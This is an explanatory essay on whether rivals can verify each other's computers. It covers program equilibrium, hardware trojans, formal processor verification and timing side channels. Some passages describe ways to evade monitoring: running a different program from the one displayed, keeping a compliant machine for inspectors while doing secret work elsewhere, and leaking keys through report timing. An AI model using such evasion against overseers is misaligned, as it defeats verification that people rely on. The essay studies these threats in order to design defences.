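# Provably trustworthy hardware: whether rivals can verify each other's computers, and what it costs

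## What rivals must know before relying on each other's computers

Provably trustworthy hardware is computer hardware whose owner can show a distrustful outsider what it does and that it contains no backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone undisclosed access or control. Engineers have built parts of it. Some chips come with mathematical proofs about their design, and others sign statements about the software they run. A complete version would let governments, companies or AI systems that distrust each other make agreements they now have to refuse, because each could be sure what the other's computers were doing.

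The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a standard game theory model of an agreement that fails for lack of trust. Two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who reason correctly both defect and get 1 each, even though both would get 3 by cooperating. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because a player still gains by breaking the promise and can't be punished in a later round.

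In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had each player hand in a computer program that picks the player's move. Because a program is also a text file, each program can read the other. Suppose both players hand in the same short program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who hands in anything else faces a defector and gets 1 at best. Neither player can gain by switching alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz called such an equilibrium between programs a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved that, in other games too, programs that compare texts can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least what that player could secure against the others' worst efforts (1 point in this example). If one program differs, the others play whatever moves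 limit its owner to that amount.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 had already written about games between programs. LaVictoire (2014) calls the program that requires an exact match CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique. One stray space is enough to break the match, and later work has mostly tried to make the test less sensitive to such differences. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced matching with proof, so that programs with different texts can still cooperate. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) had programs simulate each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it,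 and defects if it finds none. They show that no opponent can exploit it. The length limit matters for the mirror-image program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If its proofs can be at most ten characters long, it will cooperate even with a program that always defects, because no proof that short exists.

All these results take for granted that the program on display is the program that runs. In Tennenholtz's setting a shared computer receives both programs, compares them and runs them, so the question never comes up. Critch and colleagues assume that each side has a full view of the other's "true operating procedures", and in their examples every program simply carries a valid copy of its own source code. Without that assumption a player can display the cooperative program, run one that defects, and collect 5 while the honest side gets 0. The honest side's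 proof may have been perfectly valid. It was a proof about a program nobody was running. (There is a smaller gap as well. Tennenholtz points out that the computer need not be the authority that carries out the moves. If the program's output is "ship the grain", somebody still has to ship the grain.)

How confident a player must be before cooperating depends on how much it would lose if betrayed. Let *p* be the probability that the other side's displayed program is the real one, and suppose that otherwise the other side defects. Running the cooperative program then earns 3*p* points on average, and refusing to cooperate earns 1, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds one third. This threshold is low because the worst result in this game is zero points. If a betrayed player instead loses *L* points, the condition becomes 3*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* > (1 + *L*)/(3 + *L*). For a loss of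 97 points, the player needs more than 98 percent confidence. Rivals with armies probably face a threshold closer to 98 percent than to one third.

### Watching the construction

Some of the early discussion of this gap took place on mailing lists and forums about future AI. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) wrote that two AIs that want to cooperate can either trade or merge, as two companies can. To merge, they would build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and give it all their information and assets. One of Dai's reasons for favouring a merger applies directly to hardware. The AIs would need to check the new machine only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

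Dai named the idea "secure joint construction" in 2009, in the comments under *Freaky fairness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai argued there that two AIs meeting for the first time could prove their source code to each other if each rebuilt itself from scratch while the other monitored the work. Dai credited this proposal to Tim Freeman and extended it to mergers, which need the same capability because both parties watch a new machine being built and then transfer their resources to it.

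Another participant, who posted as cousin_it, asked for a model precise enough to program. In the model Dai offered, a construction service takes a string of code from each player and builds one machine for each distinct string. Each player may then hand its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. The common program cooperates if every player submitted it and handed over their resources, and otherwise it defects. With the payoffs above, a player who submits the common program but holds its resources back faces a defecting machine and gets at most 1 point instead of 3. The model works only by assuming a construction service that both sides trust, which real rivals lack.

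Years later the forum returned to the problem and asked how a running system could prove to another what code it is running now, let alone what it will run tomorrow. One answer was to find out by measurement, attaching instruments to the processor, reading out the memory, and reconstructing the program. This could fail because the processor being tested may not be the one that does the work, someone may have tampered with the instrument, or the memory may hold something else an hour later. A large AI system also runs on many machines at once, so there may be no single machine to inspect.

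Proving that a computer runs a certain program does not prove that its owner runs nothing else, and better instruments would not change this. The owner can keep one compliant machine for the inspectors and another in a different building. One suggested remedy is to make the owner use all its spare capacity on a task that is hard to do and easy to check, such as inverting hash functions, so that none is left for secret work. But this works only if the inspectors already know how much capacity the owner has, and a faster algorithm or an undeclared data centre would make their calculation wrong. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust ИИ compute* (ИИ is the Russian abbreviation for AI) adds that monitoring can make the problem worse. A scheme governs only the computers enrolled in it, and if monitoring makes those computers slow and expensive, their owners have a strong incentive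 to take serious work elsewhere.

A milder form of the problem already exists between AI companies and the public. Before releasing a model, a company may publish its safety claims and invite outside auditors to test them. *Safety cases we can check together* points out that even when the auditors' tools are open for anyone to read, no outsider can confirm that the system being tested is the one the company released.

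### From specification to working chip

Joint construction also leaves the parts unverified. Two delegations can watch technicians assemble a server and learn nothing about the processors inside it. To know what those processors do, the delegations would have to trace each chip back through its own manufacture, which involves many parties.

| Stage | What happens | How a backdoor could enter |
|---|---|---|
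| Specification | Engineers state precisely what the chip must do | The statement leaves some inputs or functions uncovered |
| RTL (register-transfer level) | Engineers describe the chip in code, much as programmers write software | A designer, or the supplier of a ready-made block, adds a few lines |
| Gates | Software translates the RTL into a network of simple logic elements | The translation software adds or alters some of them |
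| Layout | Software and engineers turn the network into a map of shapes and wires | Someone with access to the file edits the map |
| Fabrication | A factory forms the shapes on silicon, layer by layer | The factory changes a layer, or the properties of a few transistors |
| Packaging | A contractor cuts the silicon into chips, encloses them and tests them | The contractor substitutes a look-alike or adds a second chip |
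| Firmware | The vendor loads the low-level software that starts and configures the chip | A malicious version arrives at the start, or years later as an update |

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. It can be as small as an extra circuit that waits for one particular 64-bit number and then gives whoever sent it full control of the processor. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a tester trying a billion every second would need roughly 585 years to try them all. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss the circuit, because the chip works normally until it receives that number.

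The field therefore relies on formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. A proof can cover every input at once, but it applies only to the version of the design that was analyzed. If engineers prove a property of the RTL, the result carries over to the gates only if someone also shows that the gates match the RTL. Each further step down the table needs a similar check, and different companies, often in different countries, control different rows.

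### Evidence for one side, secrecy for the other

The prover is the party that owns the computer and wants to show what it does. The verifier must be convinced, and may also want to steal the prover's secrets. In an agreement between equals, each side plays both roles, since each has computers the other worries about.

The most convincing evidence would be complete disclosure, in which the prover hands over the RTL, the layout and all the software, and lets the verifier's engineers take sample chips apart. No serious rival would agree to this, because it would give the verifier the prover's best designs and very likely a list of weaknesses to attack. The same conflict arises between suppliers and customers in ordinary commerce. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* (Chaki, Schallhart and Veith, 2007) describes a software supplier who has verified a component but cannot convince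 the customer of it without revealing the source code. The customer can insist on verification only through legal requirements, which have little force between hostile states.

Inspection is a threat to the prover because the verifier's measuring device is another computer that the prover has no reason to trust. Arms-control inspectors face the same problem when they measure warheads. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a workaround by Cankaya for data going in and out of a building. An optical splitter, which contains no electronics, sends the same light signal to both parties, so each can process it on its own computer without connecting their electronics.

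A mutually trusted chip, one that both rivals accept as doing only what they agreed, would resolve the conflict more generally. It could access the prover's secrets, check them against the agreement, and report only whether the agreed program ran. The prover must be sure that the chip reveals nothing else, and the verifier must be sure that its report is true. But whoever designs or manufactures the chip is well placed to cheat the other side.

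### The argument in five premises

The case for building such hardware, as a way for rivals to cooperate, rests on five premises.

1. Engineers can prove that the chip's design does what its specification requires and nothing more.
2. They can prove that the design does not leak secrets, including through side channels, which are unintended routes such as timing or power use.
3. Someone can show that the manufactured chip matches the design.
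4. The prover can show that the checked chip is the one still in use, for instance by attestation, a signed statement from the device about what it is and which software it runs.
5. All of this costs less than the rivals gain from cooperating.

If all five hold, rivals can rely on each other's computers and have a reason to pay to do so. The technical premises must all hold, so modest doubts about each add up. If a verifier is 90 percent confident of each of the first four, and the doubts are independent, its confidence in all four together is about 66 percent. That is enough for the mild version of the prisoner's dilemma, which required only one third, but far too little for the version in which a betrayed player loses 97 points. Reaching 98 percent overall would take about 99.5 percent on each.

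The same game illustrates the cost premise. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 points more to each player than mutual defection, so with perfect assurance a player should be willing to give up as many as 2 points for it. In the mild version, a player with 66 percent confidence earns just under 2 points on average by cooperating, and the most that player should give up falls to a little less than 1 point. Weaker assurance therefore has to cost less. Some proposals try to avoid the hardest premises, for example by using only chips simple enough to inspect, but they must still satisfy the cost premise.

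### Knowing the program without knowing what it will do

Even proof of exactly what a rival's computer is running would tell the verifier less than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. CliqueBot is a few lines long, and anyone who knows that it is running knows what it will do. The program that runs a large neural network is also fairly short and mostly multiplies big tables of numbers, but the network's behaviour depends on what those numbers are. There are billions of them, produced by training, and no engineer wrote them or can tell what the network will do simply by reading them. Hardware could therefore establish exactly which numbers are in use and still leave the verifier with little idea of how the system will act.

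Marcellino objected to the whole literature on AIs that cooperate by proving things about each other's code, because the "source code" is likely to be a neural network and it is not at all clear that the proofs are feasible to compute. One reply doubted that this would stay true of much more advanced systems. That may be right, but it doesn't help rivals who use networks now. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, the questioner compared AIs that read each other's code to humans who try to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Dai answered that AIs without explicit goals could still negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise, and that this would probably be much easier for them than anything comparable is for humans. That may be true, but if neither party can interpret the successor network, both can watch every step of its construction and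 still not know what they have built.

Another participant made a more modest proposal, in which each side's network would score a situation and a joint program would add up the scores. The joint program would be short enough to verify, so each side could be certain that the machine had added the scores correctly. Each side could still not know how the other's network would score a situation.

Many agreements need no such prediction, because they concern the computing itself. A rule might say that a data centre runs only the model that evaluators tested, or that nobody trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. To check compliance with such a rule, the verifier needs to know what the machines did, not how the model would behave.

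## Proving that a chip design does what it should and nothing more

The first of the five premises concerns the design alone. Engineers must be able to prove that a chip's RTL, or better still its network of gates, does what the specification requires and nothing else. This kind of proof is easier for hardware than for most software, because a digital chip has a fixed number of parts and changes state in regular steps.

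### From a circuit to a theorem

A digital circuit consists of registers, which store bits, and logic gates, which compute new bits from the stored bits and the circuit's inputs. All the registers update together at each tick of a clock, so engineers can model the circuit as a state machine. Its state is the contents of all the registers, and a single function gives the next state from the current state and inputs.

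The smallest useful example is a one-bit adder, which handles one column of a sum. It takes two bits, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the column to the right. It produces a sum bit *s*, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and a new carry *d*, which is 1 when at least two of them are. In ordinary arithmetic, the specification is *a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*d*. The three inputs have only eight possible combinations, so checking the equation for each one proves the adder correct. For example, if the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, *s* is 0 and *d* is 1, and both sides equal 2.

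A chain of 32 such adders has 65 input bits, giving twice as many combinations as the trojan's 64-bit trigger. That is too many to test, but algebra can prove the chain correct. Suppose the first *n* columns are correct, so that *A* + *B* + *c* = *S* + 2ⁿ*d*, where *A*, *B* and *S* are *n*-bit numbers, *c* is the carry into the first column and *d* is the carry out of the last. The next adder takes in *d* and satisfies *a*′ + *b*′ + *d* = *s*′ + 2*d*′. Multiplying this equation by 2ⁿ and adding it to the first cancels the term 2ⁿ*d*, leaving the first equation for *n* + 1 columns. Since the equation holds for one column, it holds for 32 or any other number.

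A processor also has to carry work over from one tick to the next. Its specification is usually the instruction set, which defines the registers and memory that a programmer can see and how each instruction changes them. The circuit's own state contains much more. A two-stage pipeline, for example, fetches one instruction while it executes the one before, so it nearly always contains a half-finished instruction that has no place in the programmer's view. The proof therefore uses an abstraction function, *abs*, which picks the programmer's view out of the full state. If the circuit goes from state *s* to state *t* while completing one instruction, the engineers must prove that

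abs(*t*) = Spec(abs(*s*)),

where Spec is the change that the instruction set prescribes. Once they have proved this for every instruction and every reachable state, and have checked that the two sides agree at the start, the two sides will agree after any number of instructions. The engineers must also prove that the circuit always does complete its next instruction, because a processor that froze would never give a wrong answer.

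### Finding the proof and checking it

Engineers use two main kinds of tool. The first, a model checker, takes a circuit and a property and automatically searches for a run of the circuit that violates the property. If it finds one, it prints the run tick by tick, which makes it very good for finding bugs. Many model-checking results are bounded, meaning they cover only a fixed number of ticks from the start, so they can miss a trojan that activates later. To cover runs of any length, a model checker can use a form of induction. It checks that the property holds for the first *k* ticks, and then that whenever it holds for *k* ticks in a row, it also holds for the next one.

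The second check often fails even when the circuit is correct, because it covers every conceivable state, including states the chip can never reach. To rule those out, the engineer has to find and prove an invariant, a fact that is true in every reachable state. Much of the labour in a large hardware proof goes into finding invariants.

With an interactive theorem prover, a person supplies the argument and the program checks every inference. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* explains that *HOL*, the system VIPER's verifiers used in the 1980s, accepts a theorem only if it was derived from the axioms by the permitted rules. Such systems can handle arguments like the one about adders of any width, but they require more from their users.

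A rival that relies on a commercial model checker has to trust a large program that it probably can't read. A written-out proof is easier to trust because it is simple to check, even though it may be very hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite a checker for the proof language MetaMath that is only 300 lines of Python. A government that didn't trust that checker could write its own in a few days.

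### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British military laboratory, designed a processor called VIPER for uses where a computer error could kill people, such as aircraft and reactor control. It was a deliberately simple 32-bit machine with no interrupts, and it halted whenever it detected an error. An advertisement described it as the first processor on the market with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

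NASA asked a Texas company, Computational Logic, to examine that claim. Brock and Hunt (1991) found in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* that no complete chain of proofs connected the four descriptions of the processor, which ranged from the instruction set down to the gates.

- Between the top two levels, the laboratory had a proof by hand. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University later showed that the second-level description was wrong, which invalidated it. (It checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction.) Cohn corrected the description and produced a machine-checked proof, which took six months and more than a million elementary inferences. The team then changed its plan, and this proof played no part in the final argument.
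- Cohn next tried to connect the top level directly to the third, a diagram of the processor's main blocks. This proof stopped partway, for lack of resources and because nobody had yet developed the necessary theory of bit strings in *HOL*.
- Between the blocks and the gates, the laboratory relied on simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns. Nobody proved that the patterns covered every case.

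The specification also had gaps. It omitted resets and what the chip should do when memory fails to respond, although both were among the chip's safety features. It defined addition as an operation on strings of bits but did not establish that the operation adds signed integers, so a programmer could not have used the specification to prove that a program computes a correct sum.

Brock and Hunt concluded in their report that VIPER "has not been formally verified". Hunt had designed a competing verified processor, and the report compares VIPER with it throughout, so they were not neutral. But Cohn had reached a similar conclusion, and John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in the report's foreword that the proof was incomplete. Kershaw remained confident in the chip because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests, and added that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim to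 have proved any physical device correct.

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the controversy as reflecting a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. A chronology in *Shelves of Technical Books* lists a VIPER lawsuit that year. MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, later distinguished formal proof, which follows the rules of logic step by step, from the rigorous argument that mathematicians normally publish. Rivals need formal proof, because readers of a rigorous argument must trust the writer's judgement at each step. Before relying on a claim that a design is "proved", a verifier needs the exact theorem and a way to run the check itself.

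### FM9001 and Silver

Hunt (1985), in *FM8501*, was the first to verify a 16-bit processor down to its gates. The 32-bit FM9001 followed and, unlike the FM8501, was manufactured. *The FM9001 Microprocessor Proof* (Brock, Hunt and Kaufmann, 1994) runs to more than 1,400 pages and includes the specification, the list of gates and every command needed to repeat the proof.

They proved that for any starting state the programmer can see and any number of instructions *n*, there is some number of clock ticks *c* after which the gates reach exactly the state that the specification gives after *n* instructions. The theorem assumes that nobody activates the hold, reset or test inputs in the meantime. A separate proof shows that a reset brings the chip into a suitable starting state.

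Brock and Hunt began in November 1989 and sent the design to the manufacturer 20 months later, at the end of July 1991. They did the design and the main proof themselves, with help from colleagues on particular parts, and spent much of the time building reusable reasoning tools. The definition of what each instruction does is 915 lines long. The proof has at least six million steps, too many to check by hand. The group tested the finished chips for more than two years and found no flaws.

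The same company built verified software on top of its processors, including an assembler, a small compiler and a program that plays the game Nim and wins whenever winning is possible (Brock and Hunt, 1994, *The FM9001 Microprocessor*). Lööw, Kumar and colleagues went further by proving a single theorem that covers both a realistic compiler and the processor its output runs on (2019, *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*). The compiler translates CakeML, a high-level language, into code for Silver, a simple general-purpose processor.

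In one example, they prove that a CakeML program for counting words returns the right count. The compiler's correctness theorem extends this result to the machine code, and the processor's theorem extends it from there to Verilog, the language that describes the circuit. Together, these theorems prove that if the program and its input are in memory at the start, the circuit will eventually halt with the correct count in its output, or with only part of the output if it runs out of memory. Nobody has to trust the compiler or the instruction set's definition, because the combined theorem is stated only in terms of the task and the circuit. The programs run without an operating system, and their input can't exceed about 5 megabytes. The group ran them on a reconfigurable chip, using ordinary commercial software to translate the Verilog into a working circuit.

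### The bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex

FM9001 and Silver were research designs. CHERIoT-Ibex is a small, security-focused 32-bit processor from Microsoft for embedded devices, with a three-stage pipeline and no cache. In an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number, which a faulty program can change to reach any part of memory. Processors in the CHERI family, including this one, replace pointers with capabilities, which are addresses with bounds, permissions and a tag that marks them as valid. Programs can make new capabilities only by narrowing existing ones, and the whole protection scheme depends on this rule, called monotonicity.

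Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, used a commercial model checker to show that, in runs of any length, the processor's reads and writes to memory match those the instruction set specifies. In the process they found about 30 bugs, four of which broke monotonicity.

One of the four involved an illegal variant of the instruction that loads a capability. The chip correctly raised an error but sent the request to memory anyway. If memory responded late enough, the result could arrive just as another instruction was finishing, and the circuit would merge the two addresses bit by bit. The merged capability could cover a different region of memory and still count as valid. To trigger the bug, a tester would have needed an illegal instruction, a slow memory response and the right instruction next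 in line. Ploix and colleagues think intensive simulation would have caught some of the 30 bugs, since the design was still young, but probably not many of the subtler ones.

The flaw was about as good a backdoor as a dishonest designer could have planted, and a reviewer could not tell from the code whether it was deliberate. A proof doesn't depend on the designer's intention, because the flaw makes the theorem false whether or not it was deliberate.

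The group also applied the method to the ordinary Ibex core. Ibex is the main processor in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, according to Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*. Although engineers had already tested Ibex extensively, the proof exposed a minor flaw in its memory protection.

All these processors are small. Ploix and colleagues note that when Arm's engineers applied similar methods to much more complex commercial processors, they obtained only bounded proofs, which cover a limited number of clock cycles, and left out exceptions and memory management. That work was valuable for finding bugs, but a trojan could stay dormant until after the last cycle checked. A complete proof of a chip that trains AI models would take far more work. It may not be necessary if a small, separate processor controls what the large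 one can run, because the proof could then focus on the controller and on showing that nothing can bypass it.

### What "no backdoor" means

Arms-control inspectors have had to define this requirement for their own instruments. In *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware*, Whyatt, Powers and colleagues (2024) want proof that an instrument's programming does what it should, "no more and no less", and discloses nothing it shouldn't.

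Engineers can prove that a chip does nothing more than it should without listing every possible backdoor. If the specification gives exactly one correct output for every state and every sequence of inputs, then proving that the circuit always produces that output also rules out any extra behavior. For example, the trojan described earlier, which activates on one particular 64-bit number, would make the circuit differ from its specification when it received that number, so the proof would fail.

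This works only as far as the specification and the theorem reach, and each of the proofs above stops somewhere.

| Processor | Outside the specification or the proof | A backdoor that could hide there |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Resets, forced errors, single-step mode and memory that fails to respond | Extra behaviour after a memory timeout |
| FM9001 | Hold, reset and test signals while a program runs | A function that a signal on a test pin switches on |
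| Silver | The translation from Verilog to a working circuit | Gates that the translation software adds |
| CHERIoT-Ibex | Debug mode, memory bus errors, some control registers, multiplication and division | A multiplier that gives a wrong answer for one pair of numbers |

The multiplier would be a serious gap in an agreement between rivals. Testing can't close it, because two 32-bit numbers make as many combinations as a single 64-bit trigger, but Ploix and colleagues expect that existing techniques for arithmetic circuits could. The main checks don't apply when a program uses a control register that the specification doesn't define. Engineers looking for honest mistakes can reasonably leave such cases to ordinary testing, but these cases are the first to examine if one of the engineers may be dishonest.

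A specification can also cover every case and still be too permissive. Suppose it requires a chip to output a random 128-bit number when a program requests a secret key. Every 128-bit number satisfies that requirement, including one the designer can predict. To rule out predictable numbers, the specification must state how the chip generates them, for example by a particular calculation on the output of a physical noise source. Someone must then check the noise source by other means. The same problem arises wherever a specification allows more than one output, because a dishonest designer can make the chip send a message through which output it picks.

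A backdoor may also be in the specification itself, perhaps as a maintenance mode that accepts a master password. A chip that implements that specification faithfully will pass the proof. The only defence is for both sides to read the specification, so it has to be short enough to read. A proof that compares only the values of outputs also can't detect a backdoor that works only through their timing.

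### Why Rice's theorem is not an obstacle

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem (1953) as a reason to think such proofs are impossible. Under the theorem, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program could run any given computation and open a backdoor only if that computation finishes. Deciding whether the program ever opens the backdoor means deciding whether the computation finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in every case.

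The prover chooses the design and has to supply a proof with it, so the verifier never has to judge an arbitrary design. If the design is so convoluted that nobody can find a proof, the verifier can refuse the chip, whether or not it contains a backdoor. Some harmless designs will fail this test, which restricts the prover's choice of designs but does not endanger the verifier.

The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory, whereas a chip's memory is finite. FM9001's 16 main registers hold 512 bits, which can take about 10¹⁵⁴ values. A search through all of them would eventually give a definite answer, although not within the lifetime of the universe. In practice, labour and computing time limit hardware proofs, and engineers can save a good deal of both by keeping the design simple.

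### Proofs about models, and the physical chip

Tegmark and Omohundro base a much larger proposal on such proofs. They want hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a checkable proof that the program obeys agreed rules. People would write the rules, AI would write the programs and proofs, and a small trusted checker would verify the proofs. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. They add that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may find.

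In *flexHEG*, a talk on hardware for governing AI, the researcher David Dalrymple, who goes by Davidad, cites a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2013 to 2017. He believes it showed that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, and concludes that if attacker and defender both become as capable as possible, the defender wins in software. He considers it less clear that anyone can secure hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks.

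The main objection to provably trustworthy hardware is that a proof is about a mathematical model of the chip, and the model may be wrong. Kershaw made this point about VIPER, writing that "ultimately physics makes its own rules". For example, in many memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can flip bits in nearby cells, and attackers have used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to get around security protections. A proof that assumes memory always returns whatever was last written to it is still valid mathematics, but the assumption is false for these chips.

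In an online discussion of the proposal, Omohundro replied that the model should include the physics. Engineers would model the memory's electromagnetic and material behaviour, prove which read patterns are dangerous, and translate programs into equivalent ones that never produce those patterns. Tegmark and Omohundro list the more general task of bounding the error between a physical device and its mathematical approximation as an open problem.

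The reply is right in principle, and it would turn a vague worry into a list of testable assumptions. It doesn't remove the worry, because someone still has to measure the physical constants on real chips, and the proof covers only the kinds of disturbance included in the model. But the objection doesn't affect the first premise, which concerns only the design.

### How much labour AI saves

The older proofs took skilled people months or years. AI has changed this quickly, at least for software. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof from a human-written specification, it succeeded in 82 percent of cases in Dafny, whose tools find part of the proof automatically, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Failures matter less here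 than in most uses of AI, because the proof checker rejects a bad proof and the AI can try again.

Tegmark expected these rates to improve soon, and AI's earlier progress in proving mathematical theorems gives some reason to agree. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, an OpenAI system proved 56.5 percent of MetaMath's theorems in 2020, and a system from Meta proved 82.6 percent in 2022.

None of these figures measures the labour saved on a processor. The hardest manual work on CHERIoT-Ibex was finding invariants. The engineers did this by studying one failed proof attempt after another, and they were already working on automating it. AI seems well suited to this too. It can propose thousands of candidates, and a wrong one does no harm because its proof will fail, so the prover could even leave all of this work to an AI that nobody trusts.

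### The cost of the right specification

No proof checker can confirm that a specification is the right one. Lööw and colleagues illustrate their method with a small circuit that counts pulses and, in their description, sets a signal called *done* after 10 of them. They prove that if pulses keep coming, *done* eventually becomes true. The proof is correct, but the code waits until the count exceeds 10, so if the count starts at zero it needs an eleventh pulse. The theorem doesn't settle which number was intended, since it would also hold for a circuit that waited for 200 pulses or set *done* at once. This is no fault in an example meant only to illustrate the method, but a dishonest designer could exploit a theorem this weak.

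If a specification demands too much, the proof fails and the engineers look into it. In *VeriCHERI* (2024), a separate effort to prove the security of CHERIoT-Ibex, the first attempt failed because the specification didn't include every place where the processor can hold a capability. After several rounds, the group had found 40 such places and two security bugs. But nobody gets a warning when a specification demands too little, because the proof succeeds. AI makes this problem more pressing because it can prove weak theorems as quickly as strong ones.

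Writing a complete specification also takes a lot of labour. Ploix and colleagues describe an earlier proof about a related processor, for which engineers translated the specification by hand. Instructions could fail in more than a dozen ways, and the engineers had no time to specify them all, so they verified only the instructions that succeed. For CHERIoT-Ibex, Ploix's group avoided most of this work with a program that translates the published specification automatically. They had to modify the specification first, and they acknowledge that their result applies to the modified version. The translator is experimental, and the last steps of the argument are worked out on paper. One of those steps assumes, so far without proof, that the processor and the specification start in matching states.

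Two rivals would have to go through every such item together. Neither can leave the reading to the other, or to an AI that the other supplied. A simple chip makes this manageable, since an expert could read the 915 lines for FM9001's instructions in a few days. The design of a shared checking chip doesn't need to be secret, so both sides could publish it, as the designers of FM9001 and Ibex did. Each side could then rerun the proof on its own computers. Rivals have one advantage over ordinary engineering teams, because each side has a strong reason to look for cases that the other left out.

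## Proving that a chip leaks no secrets, and the speed this costs

A chip can compute every answer correctly and still leak secrets through the time it takes, because an instruction set specifies the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. The second premise therefore needs a separate proof that nothing secret affects what an outsider can observe.

Both the prover and the verifier need a mutually trusted chip to keep a secret. The verifier needs it to protect the key that signs the chip's reports, because a prover who learned that key could forge them.

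Suppose the chip sends the verifier one report a minute, and a dishonest designer has made exactly when it sends each report depend on the prover's data. If the verifier can distinguish 1,000 different delays, each report carries about 10 extra bits, which is enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 minutes even if every report is true. Copying a one-terabyte neural network at this rate would take about 1.5 million years, so the prover should worry mainly about short secrets. But a key may be all the verifier needs if it already has an encrypted copy of the network.

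### One program, two secrets, two running times

Main memory is slow, so processors keep copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. In this example, a read takes 2 clock ticks from the cache and 100 from main memory. A program has a table with two entries, far apart in memory, both containing the number 7. The program reads entry 0, then reads entry *s*, where *s* is a secret bit, and outputs the number it found in entry *s*.

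If *s* is 0, the first read takes 100 ticks and leaves a copy of entry 0 in the cache, so the second read takes only 2, for a total of 102. If *s* is 1, the second read also goes to main memory, and the total is 200. The output is 7 both times, as the specification requires, but anyone who can time the reads accurately can work out *s*.

Neither run is wrong by itself, since the instruction set permits any duration. The leak shows up only when someone compares two runs that differ in nothing except the secret. Noninterference is the property that all such pairs look the same from outside. For every public input *p* and any two secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

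Obs(*p*, *s*₁) = Obs(*p*, *s*₂),

where Obs is everything the observer can see, including when each output appears. The program above fails, because one side of the equation is "7 after 102 ticks" and the other is "7 after 200 ticks".

Disproving noninterference requires comparing two runs of a circuit, while a single bad run can disprove correctness. Model checkers can make this comparison by modeling two copies of the circuit with different secrets, but that squares the number of possible states.

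A chip can also meet its specification and still leak secrets if the specification leaves choices open. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives the example of a processor that may choose when to respond to an interrupt, a signal to stop and deal with something else, and that responds immediately if and only if a secret bit is 1. *Granite* lets engineers pick any rule for such choices, provided the rule uses only public information.

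### Why fast processors leak

Removing the cache would stop the leak in the example, but every read would then take 100 ticks. Most features that make processors fast can leak in the same way, because they save time only under some condition, and that condition may depend on a secret. For example, some multipliers finish early if either number is zero.

Leaks get worse when programs share hardware. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes two programs that take turns on one processor. The operating system keeps their memory separate, but they use the same cache. When the first program's data pushes the second's out of the cache, the second program's next read of that data is slow, so it can infer which part of memory the first one used.

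Speculative execution has been the hardest feature to deal with. A processor often reaches a fork in a program before it knows which way to go, so it guesses, carries on, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces in caches and elsewhere, which can reveal secrets. Researchers disclosed this family of weaknesses, called Spectre, in 2018 and have kept finding new variants since. Cryptographers had for years written programs whose running time doesn't depend on the secret, but Spectre showed that even these could leak it when the processor guessed wrong.

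### Dividing the proof between chip and program

No processor can satisfy noninterference for every program, since a program may print its secrets. Engineers therefore use a leakage contract, which lists what is allowed to affect timing. The list typically contains the path a program takes, the memory addresses it uses, and the numbers it gives to instructions whose duration varies. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) explains how this splits the proof in two. The chip's designers prove that nothing outside the list affects timing, and the programmers prove that no secret affects anything on it. The second proof fails for the program with the table, because *s* determines an address it uses.

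A contract is worthless if the chip doesn't honour it. HACL*, a library of formally verified cryptographic code, assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, and Lau and colleagues point out that on some processors it doesn't. It is safer to derive the contract from the design itself. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) presents a method that does this from the RTL, and then proves that the resulting list covers every possible timing leak in the processor. (RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may use freely.)

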